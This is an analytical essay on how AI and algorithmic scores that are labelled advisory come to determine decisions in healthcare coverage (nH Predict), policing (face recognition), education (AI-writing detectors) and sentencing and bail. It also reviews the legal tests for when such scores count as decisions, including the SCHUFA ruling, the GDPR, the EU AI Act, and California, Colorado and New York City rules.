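An AI can also state its confidence in each case, so users can check the doubtful answers rather than doubt them all equally. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched cars with an AI search tool, and almost half of them chose wrongly on a task that the AI handled badly. When the researchers coloured the answers to show how confident the model was, accuracy rose significantly. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several decision aids. Showing the AI's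 confidence and asking questions that prompted reflection each made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Written and visual explanations had no significant effect.

Bo and colleagues' experiment shows how a confidence signal can fail. It highlighted words based on the model's uncertainty about the next word. This differs from uncertainty about the answer, since the model may be choosing between two ways of phrasing a correct point. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but did not get significantly better at telling which advice to follow.

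The confidence figure also has to be accurate. Warren and colleagues paired high and low certainty equally with right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage gave no indication of whether the AI was correct. People still used the verdict 63% of the time when the stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. A vendor that overstated its confidence could therefore increase reliance on wrong scores.

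Customers can check a confidence figure against outcomes. If a vendor marks 100 scores as 90% certain and only 60 prove correct, customers who learn the outcomes can see that the figure was wrong. A general warning such as "may contain errors" would be true of any set of scores. The figure is more useful to the person deciding, and it also gives that person something specific to complain about, which may be one reason vendors prefer the general wording.

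## How does a score marked advisory come to settle the decision?

Supervisors, performance targets and fear of blame can lead people to follow a score they distrust. The score can therefore settle an organisation's decisions in practice, even if staff have read the advisory label and believe it.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Consider a user who cares only about staying out of trouble. Let *q* be the chance, as the user sees it, that the score is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for following a wrong score, and *O* the blame for overriding a right one. The expected blame is *q* × *F* for following the score and (1 − *q*) × *O* for overriding it, so the user does better to override only if:

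*q* > *O* / (*O* + *F*)

Suppose an employee who overrides a right score has to justify herself to a manager, while one who follows a wrong score has only done what everyone else would have done. If the penalty for overriding a right score (*O*) is 4 and the penalty for following a wrong one (*F*) is 1, she overrides only when she thinks the score is more than 80% likely to be wrong. A warning that raises her estimate from 20% to 30% doesn't change her decision. She would follow even a score she expected to be wrong three times out of four, and a label can't fix that, because she already doubts the score. Her employer could lower the threshold to 50% by raising *F* to 4 or cutting *O* to 1.

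A warning is somewhat more effective if, with some effort, she can find out for certain whether the score is right. If she doesn't check, she follows the score, and her expected blame is 0.2 without the warning and 0.3 with it. The warning therefore justifies 50% more effort on checking. Raising *F* to 4 without a warning justifies four times the original effort. If she has forty files on her desk, a check may take more effort than any of these amounts.

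Real users are less selfish than this, and concern for the patient or defendant works like a higher *F*. But the economist Alex Albright found signs of self-protection among bail judges in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compares cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime, which means a lower *F* in the model. A busy judge might also accept a recommendation to save time, so the result doesn't prove that blame was the reason.

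### When a prediction becomes a staff target

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older American may go from hospital to a nursing home for daily rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme, typically covers up to 100 days of this after a three-day hospital stay. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version, receive a set payment for each member, so they save money when patients go home sooner. Many of these insurers have used nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

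NaviHealth calls the tool "a guide" and says the company does not use it to decide coverage. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated that claim in 2023, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One patient, 85-year-old Frances Walter, had a shattered shoulder. In 2019 the tool estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A naviHealth doctor cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified, and two days later, on day 17, her insurer stopped paying. She could not yet dress herself or use a toilet without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

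Internal documents that the reporters obtained are stronger evidence of a policy than the single case from 2019. In 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' total days within 3% of the tool's estimates, and for 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. One case manager described a load of 27 patients. If the tool's average estimate were 17 days, those patients would have 459 predicted days in total, and the 1% target would leave about four and a half days to spare across all of them. In one case that nursing homes reported to the Senate, the tool predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would put the case manager's total 3.5% over the estimate, unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

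Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that naviHealth dismissed her for filing documents late and missing performance goals, including this one. The company answered that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients or judge staff by it alone. Yet it appeared in a document that listed a case manager's own goals for the year. Several former employees thought the tool was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

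UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process differently. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but must refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. Only these doctors can deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. If so, a cautious coordinator can always approve. But the company also says that coordinators use the tool to help set the date of each review, though they make the final choice. A doctor who has never seen the estimate may therefore be deciding on a date taken from it.

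The value of the doctor's review depends on how carefully the doctor reads the file. Ross and Herman report that when staff complained that one reviewer kept rejecting their advice to extend care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of the complaint and trains reviewers to read everything.

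Mistakes of this kind seldom come back to the insurer. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the "90% error rate" in many news stories comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The true error rate could be much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But suppose that 300 of every 1,000 denials were wrong. Two patients would appeal and about 1.8 would win, so fewer than one wrong denial in 150 would ever count against anybody. (Appeals may be more common than the complaint alleges. Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval, and won more than 80% of those appeals.)

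*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on insurers' own figures. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, refusals rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company's overall refusal rate barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

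The timing fits the suspicion that nH Predict drove the refusals, since 2022 was naviHealth's first full year of managing these cases for UnitedHealthcare. But the figures count refusals to admit patients, while the staff targets concerned how long admitted patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the tool made no decisions about admission. In its court filing, the group says coordinators have not used the tool for any part of advance approval since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then.

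The investigators also found a second tool with an unusually strict advisory label. According to the minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee in 2021, the company's Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case" and only pointed the doctor or nurse to the relevant evidence. The committee heard that it cut each review by six to ten minutes, and voted to adopt it. Reviewers may have saved some of that time by no longer hunting for documents. If they saved the rest by reading less, the label doesn't make up for the lost reading. Refusals went up in tests of a third tool because, according to the minutes, the original reviewers had missed evidence. If that is right, some of the extra refusals were correct.

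No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined patients' coverage. In a lawsuit that patients' families filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, a judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the families accuse it of breaking that promise.

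The families have since won access to evidence about workplace pressure. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators since November 2017, but not the source code. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025. Arguments over class status in that case run until April 2027, under the US District Court for the Western District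 of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

### When a lead becomes an identification

Police forces commonly treat a face-recognition match as an investigative lead, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. This requirement protects suspects only if the other evidence is independent of the match.

Detroit police ran petrol-station video of a carjacking through face-recognition software and then put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a lineup. The victim picked her out, and police arrested her in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause for the arrest. Her lawyer planned to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025).

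In a brief in the case, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, argued that a lineup of this kind is inherently suggestive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a match is right half the time, and a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when the culprit is in the lineup. If the witness would pick an innocent stranger only 5% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 94%. But the software selects people who look like the person in the video. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to only 67%. The officer can cite both the match and the identification, but the identification adds much less than it seems to.

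Judge Chad Meredith took a harder line in Kentucky in November 2026, when he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio. Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail over a bad cheque, although he later showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied on a face recognition match alone, against a police department policy that treats matches only as leads. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and he denied the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

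In the model's terms, Meredith raised *F* for an officer who only follows a match, while the Detroit ruling left it low for one who also arranges a lineup. An officer who reads both decisions has a reason to arrange a lineup after every match, although the lineup protects the officer in court better than it protects an innocent person who looks like the suspect.

Officers can also drop the advisory label when they pass the match on, so the judge who signs the warrant can't take it into account. In Meredith's view, a judge would probably have refused to sign the warrant for Vizcay Osorio's arrest after a full explanation of the detective's reasoning. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation on behalf of Robert Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where the crime took place. The software had put him on a list of possible matches. According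 to the complaint, the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification and left out evidence in Dillon's favour when applying for the warrant.

*False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports another such allegation, against police in Fargo, North Dakota. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), US marshals arrested the woman at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, she spent six months in jail, and she is now seeking $10 million.

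Vendors' disclaimers have not prevented such uses. Futurism's *Panopticon Problems* notes that the face-search company Clearview AI says on its website that it does not guarantee accuracy. Police in one murder investigation nevertheless used a Clearview match to get a warrant to search the home of a suspect's girlfriend. A judge excluded the match and everything police found through the warrant, and prosecutors appealed. Most users of a bad score never face a penalty as heavy as losing evidence in a murder trial, which can also let a guilty person go free.

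The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counts 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. We can infer little from this count about how often officers follow a bad match, because police don't report how many matches they investigated and discarded, and an innocent person who takes a plea deal may never learn that software identified them.

### When a percentage becomes an accusation

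In schools and universities, a cut-off can determine whether a score leads to a charge of cheating. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays for plagiarism, added a detector for AI writing in April 2023. It reports the percentage of an essay that its model classifies as AI-written. The report carries a warning that the detector can be wrong and should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Turnitin now shows no figure for results between 1% and 19%, because false alarms are more common in that range. As a result, an essay that moves from 19% to 20% goes from looking almost clean to showing a percentage.

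A lecturer can easily misread that number, taking a result of 60% to mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. Even a very low rate of false alarms can also produce many false accusations. Suppose the detector flags 1% of honest essays and 80% of those written by AI. If a tenth of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 800 of these and 90 honest ones, so about 10% of the flagged students are innocent. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 160 of them and 98 honest essays, so 38% of the flagged students are innocent. The lecturer can't tell from the report which of these situations applies.

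Vanderbilt University did a simpler version of this calculation in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so Turnitin's claimed false-alarm rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Vanderbilt switched the detector off. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector a month earlier because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it had recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. False alarms can also fall mainly on one group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged an average of 61% of them.

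Australian Catholic University kept Turnitin's detector for longer. Australia's ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. By the university's account, staff treated the score as advisory when they reached a verdict.

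But the label does not cover what happens before the verdict. In this case, the score determined which students had to prove their innocence. Students told ABC that the university had asked them for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had written their own work, and some waited months with their results withheld. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

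### A warning that judges had to receive

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to make a warning about risk scores effective by requiring it. In 2013, police in La Crosse linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing further crimes. The trial judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings the vendor kept secret.

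In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the court upheld the sentence but ruled that a judge may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must also carry written cautions.

- The vendor keeps its method secret, so nobody can see how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person as high-risk.
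- The tool relies on a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often.
- Its makers developed it to help prison authorities after sentencing.

These cautions are far more specific than "may contain errors", but a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that they would make judges more sceptical. The cautions don't specify how strong the criticisms are, or whether a judge should discount a high score a little or ignore it. The comment added that judges feel pressure to use such tools and may lack the means to evaluate them. The requirement for independent reasons has the same weakness as the Detroit lineup, because a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find other grounds for a long sentence in the same file.

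There is hardly any direct evidence of the cautions' effect. A useful test would compare sentences in Wisconsin before and after 2016 for offenders with similar scores, or compare reports with and without the cautions. The closest thing to a measurement is an earlier Wisconsin case that ProPublica described in *Machine Bias* (2016). Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores and gave him two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that without the score.

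The judge estimated that the score had added six months to the sentence. He changed his mind after someone who knew the tool gave him a specific warning at a hearing about that one sentence. A standard paragraph in every report is a much weaker warning. However, one judge's memory of his own reasoning is weak evidence.

### Judges who pay little attention

Larger studies of American courts give a different picture, in which judges often override scores and sometimes stop looking at them.

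Virginia introduced a risk score in 2002 to help judges find non-violent offenders whom they could safely keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the scores lengthened sentences for high-scoring defendants and shortened them for low-scoring ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges have aims in sentencing besides preventing reoffending. The tool gives young defendants high scores because they reoffend more often, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy.

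A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson's study of more than a million cases, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the default more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants, so judges' freedom to depart from a score isn't always good for the people it describes.

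The model explains much of this when applied separately to lenient and harsh scores. A judge who follows a lenient score and releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face headlines, while hardly anyone notices a harmless defendant who stays in jail, so *F* is high and *O* is low. With values of 4 and 1, the judge overrides once the score seems more than 20% likely to be wrong. For a harsh score the values swap, and the threshold is 80%. A self-protecting judge would thus override lenient scores often and harsh ones rarely. Virginia's judges did the opposite for young defendants, perhaps because an old and respectable tradition of mercy protects a judge from blame as well as a score does.

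Judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored their state's sentencing tool. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials, who called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time". Pruss thinks judges ignored it because the state's sentencing commission had altered it after years of public opposition, counties had their own customs about pre-sentence reports, and judges were poorly informed about it, rather than because they distrusted algorithms.

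A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared bail decisions made with and without a risk report. Seeing the report made little difference to the decisions. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the report did not make the decisions significantly more accurate, and that the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge.

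Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges elsewhere and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Frequent overrides therefore show that a score isn't binding, but not that overriding it improves decisions.

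### Where scores bind and where they don't

The table compares the settings by what a user risks in each.

| Setting | Cost of departing from the score | Cost of following a wrong score | What users do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation stays (nH Predict) | A missed target and perhaps the job | Small, as few patients appeal | Mostly follow, according to former staff |
| Face matches | Perhaps the only suspect | A lawsuit, rarely and years later | Unknown overall, with 15 known wrongful arrests |
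| AI-writing detectors | A cheat may go unpunished | The student contests the charge | Open a case, then dismiss some |
| Lenient bail scores | Little, since few notice needless detention | Headlines if the defendant reoffends | Often override |
| Sentencing scores in Virginia | Little | Little | Follow at first, then less |
| Sentencing tool in Pennsylvania | None | None | Ignore |

The clearest difference between naviHealth's case managers and American judges is whether an employer counts departures from the score. NaviHealth measured its case managers against the estimate each month. Judges have no manager who can dismiss them for overriding a score, and many keep their posts for years. Professional skill alone doesn't explain why judges felt freer to disagree, because former naviHealth staff were clinicians with their own opinions about each patient, much as judges have about each defendant.

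A score's influence also depends on what other information the decision-maker has. A judge sees a criminal record, hears from lawyers on both sides and may question the defendant. A detective with a blurred video may have only the match, and no case to pursue without it. It also matters whether the score determines which cases a person reviews, or when. Judges see a defendant whatever the score is, but a score that determines which essay to investigate or when to review a patient affects what happens even if the person making the final decision judges independently.

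The comparison has a weakness because the evidence for each kind of setting comes from different sources. The insurance and police cases came to light through lawsuits, leaked documents and reporting, which tend to expose failures. The court studies use records of ordinary cases, whatever the outcome. If researchers had data on every face match that police received, they might find that officers discard most of them. This objection applies less to naviHealth's internal target, which covered routine cases, although by the summer of 2023 the case managers in one internal presentation had exceeded it.

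There is also a case for targets that discourage overrides. If 90% of users make worse decisions when they override, such targets would improve the average decision. NaviHealth's defenders could add that nursing homes have their own reason to keep patients too long, and that most patients would rather be at home. This argument needs evidence that following the score leads to better decisions than letting people override it. When Ross and Herman asked naviHealth for peer-reviewed studies comparing the tool's predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients, the company could not point to any.

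## When does the law treat an advisory AI score as a decision?

If a lender follows a score almost every time, the company that calculates it is in effect making the lender's decisions, even if the contract calls the score advisory. In December 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that such a score can itself be a decision, although the lender is the one that refuses the loan.

### The SCHUFA ruling

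Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

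SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely consumers are to repay. A lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

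A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU examined three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The regulation doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was.
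3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU concluded that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, a bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't matter, because the relevant decision is the calculation, which involved no human. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives the same interpretation and predicts effects well beyond credit.

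The judges were trying to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which said its customers make the decisions, would have known how the score worked but owed her no explanation. The bank might have owed her one, but banks generally don't have the information.

The ruling also means that a scoring agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of Article 22's three exceptions, because the CJEU treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring provided an exception, because that law regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

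Whether a score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding about what banks do with it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not when it goes to a bank that often doesn't. SCHUFA can't tell from its own records which kind of bank it is dealing with. The court also gave no threshold, so it is unclear whether a score is a decision if lenders follow low scores in, say, 70% of cases.

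### What courts and legislators did next

Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to the public employment service, which had planned to use an algorithm to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. The service's instructions gave counsellors the final say over which group a person belonged to. The judges didn't think this settled the matter, and sent the case back for a lower court to establish how far the algorithm determined what counsellors did.

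In March 2025, a regional court in Bamberg awarded one consumer €1,000 in damages from SCHUFA, but other German courts have rejected claims where the claimant couldn't show that a company had relied heavily on the score. This is hard for claimants to show because the evidence is in the lender's files.

The CJEU returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian mobile operator had relied on the assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law (2025) explains that the company must describe which personal data it used and how far different data would have changed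 the result. Handing over the formula or listing every step of the calculation doesn't meet this requirement, because most people couldn't understand either.

An adequate explanation might be that two missed payments led to the refusal and that one would not have. A person can check and dispute that.

Agencies can no longer refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the ruling also dealt with an Austrian provision that had generally let companies refuse access on trade secret grounds.

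Legislators have been less keen to extend these rights. The German government drafted a clause in 2024 to authorise credit scoring under certain conditions, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may take fully automated decisions. It would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't directly change the CJEU's view of when a score counts as a decision.

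### Two recruiters and six rules

The tests in other laws vary widely, as one example shows. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A vendor's software gives each applicant a match score, and the employer tells its recruiters they may override the scores.

Anna reads the 40 applications with the highest scores and rejects the other 360 unread. She could open any of the rejected ones, but rarely does. Ben reads all 400 with the scores beside them. He gives more weight to experience than to the score, and departs from the score in about a fifth of cases.

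Under the GDPR, Anna's use of the score resembles the banks' use of SCHUFA's scores, since a low score almost always leads to rejection. Ben probably doesn't draw strongly on the score, but nobody can be sure without a threshold for what counts as "strongly".

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems and lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates among them. A vendor can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A tool that only sorts files by date might qualify. But the exemption is never available for a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates someone's personal characteristics, as a match score does. The Act therefore covers the software for both Anna and Ben, regardless of the recruiters' freedom to override the score.

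The vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and disregard its output. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. Anna's employer could meet these requirements even if no one ever overrode a score, because they concern what the overseer is able to do. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

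California has two sets of rules. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Ben meets this definition, but Anna doesn't for the 360 people whose applications she never opened. An earlier draft would also have covered scores that were a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that provision after businesses objected.

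The state's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, are broader. They apply to software that makes or "facilitates" a hiring decision, so they cover both recruiters. They also make clear that existing discrimination law applies to automated tools.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The score Ben uses is only one of several factors, but it changed some of his decisions, so the law covers him as well as Anna.

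New York City's hiring-tool law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Anna's rejections fit the first case, while Ben's decisions fit none of them.

| Rule | What brings a score within it | Anna | Ben | Status in late 2026 |
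|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The user draws strongly on the score | Yes | Probably not | In force |
| EU AI Act | The system evaluates job candidates | Yes | Yes | Duties postponed to December 2027 under the provisional deal |
| California privacy rules | No real human involvement | Yes | No | Compliance required from January 2027 |
| California civil rights rules | The tool makes or facilitates the decision | Yes | Yes | In force |
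| Colorado | The score is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Yes | Yes | Starts January 2027 unless a court delays it |
| New York City | The score is the only or the weightiest criterion, or overrules others | Yes | No | In force |

All six rules cover Anna, so the statement that recruiters may override the score does not protect her employer under any of them. The rules differ on whether they cover Ben, who uses the score roughly as an advisory label recommends.

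### What each test encourages an employer to do

Employers know these tests too, and can change how they work to fall outside them. If a law covers only decisions made without human involvement, the easiest way to avoid it is to add a human reviewer. Spending five minutes reading each of 400 applications takes about 33 hours, while spending five seconds approving each of the software's recommendations takes about 33 minutes. California's definition would not count the quick approvals as human involvement, but in both cases the employer's records may show that a named person reviewed the file and agreed with the score.

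A regulator could look at how long each review took or how often reviewers overrode the score. But an employer could require a few overrides a month, and evidence from bail courts suggests that overriding a score often makes decisions worse. Review time is harder to fake, although a recruiter can keep a file open without reading it.

Colorado's older privacy act already gives companies a reason to add a human to automated profiling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that people can opt out of profiling for certain decisions if the processing is solely automated or if a human only reviews it. The company may refuse the opt-out if a human is properly "involved". A company that wants to keep scoring everyone therefore has a reason to describe its staff as involved rather than as reviewers.

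New York City's test lets employers judge whether the law applies to them. A covered employer must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers after enforcement began in July 2023 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its recruiters don't rely on the score doesn't have to publish anything, not even a claim that it is exempt.

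The city did little to check compliance. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one failure to comply, while the auditors found at least 17 possible failures among the same companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Since January 2026 the city has started its own investigations and issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

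Colorado's test is harder to avoid, because a score still influences a decision when a human takes it into account. The easiest course for an employer is to assume that the law applies and post a notice. A prominent link near the application form can satisfy the notice requirement. An employer that rejects an applicant must describe the score's role within 30 days and, on request, offer "meaningful human review" as far as is commercially reasonable.

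Under the statute's definition of such a review, the reviewer must consider primary evidence such as the application, have training and authority, understand the score's limits, and "not default to the system output". The last condition makes over-reliance a legal failing, but it is hard to prove from a single case, because a reviewer who upholds a rejection may have deferred to the software or may have agreed with it after reading the file.

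Few people are likely to get this review. If Anna's employer interviews 10 of 400 applicants and one in fifty of the 390 it rejects asks for a review, somebody has to read about eight applications. That takes 40 minutes, while reading all 400 beforehand would take 33 hours. A rejected applicant can also have a wrong graduation date corrected, but the statute doesn't require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so the applicant depends on the reviewer noticing that the wrong date lowered the score.

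Some of this could still change. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules in August and set a hearing for 26 October. According to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*, officials proposed two alternative standards for deciding when a score is more than a minor factor and when to presume that it influenced the outcome. Under a presumption, the employer would have to show that its recruiter had disregarded the score, instead of the state having to show that the recruiter had used it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law and had signalled that it would challenge the replacement.

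The SCHUFA test mainly affects the vendor's incentives. A scoring company can make its customers promise not to draw strongly on its scores, then argue that any customer who did so broke the contract. The CJEU looked at how banks behaved, so a promise alone shouldn't be enough, but it might persuade a court if the claimant has no evidence of what the lender did.

### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

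The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 instead regulates the company that supplies the information. It covers a consumer reporting agency's reports about a person if the user will treat them as a factor in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. The agency must show people their files, investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. An employer needs a candidate's permission to obtain a report, and must give the candidate a copy before using it to reject them.

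An advisory label doesn't help a vendor here. Users are commonly told to treat a score as only one factor in a decision, and the Act covers that kind of use. This may explain why Moody's federal contract terms ban such uses.

A coding error in 2022 caused Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, to send lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks. Although the lenders made the loan decisions, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action by the consumers affected, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

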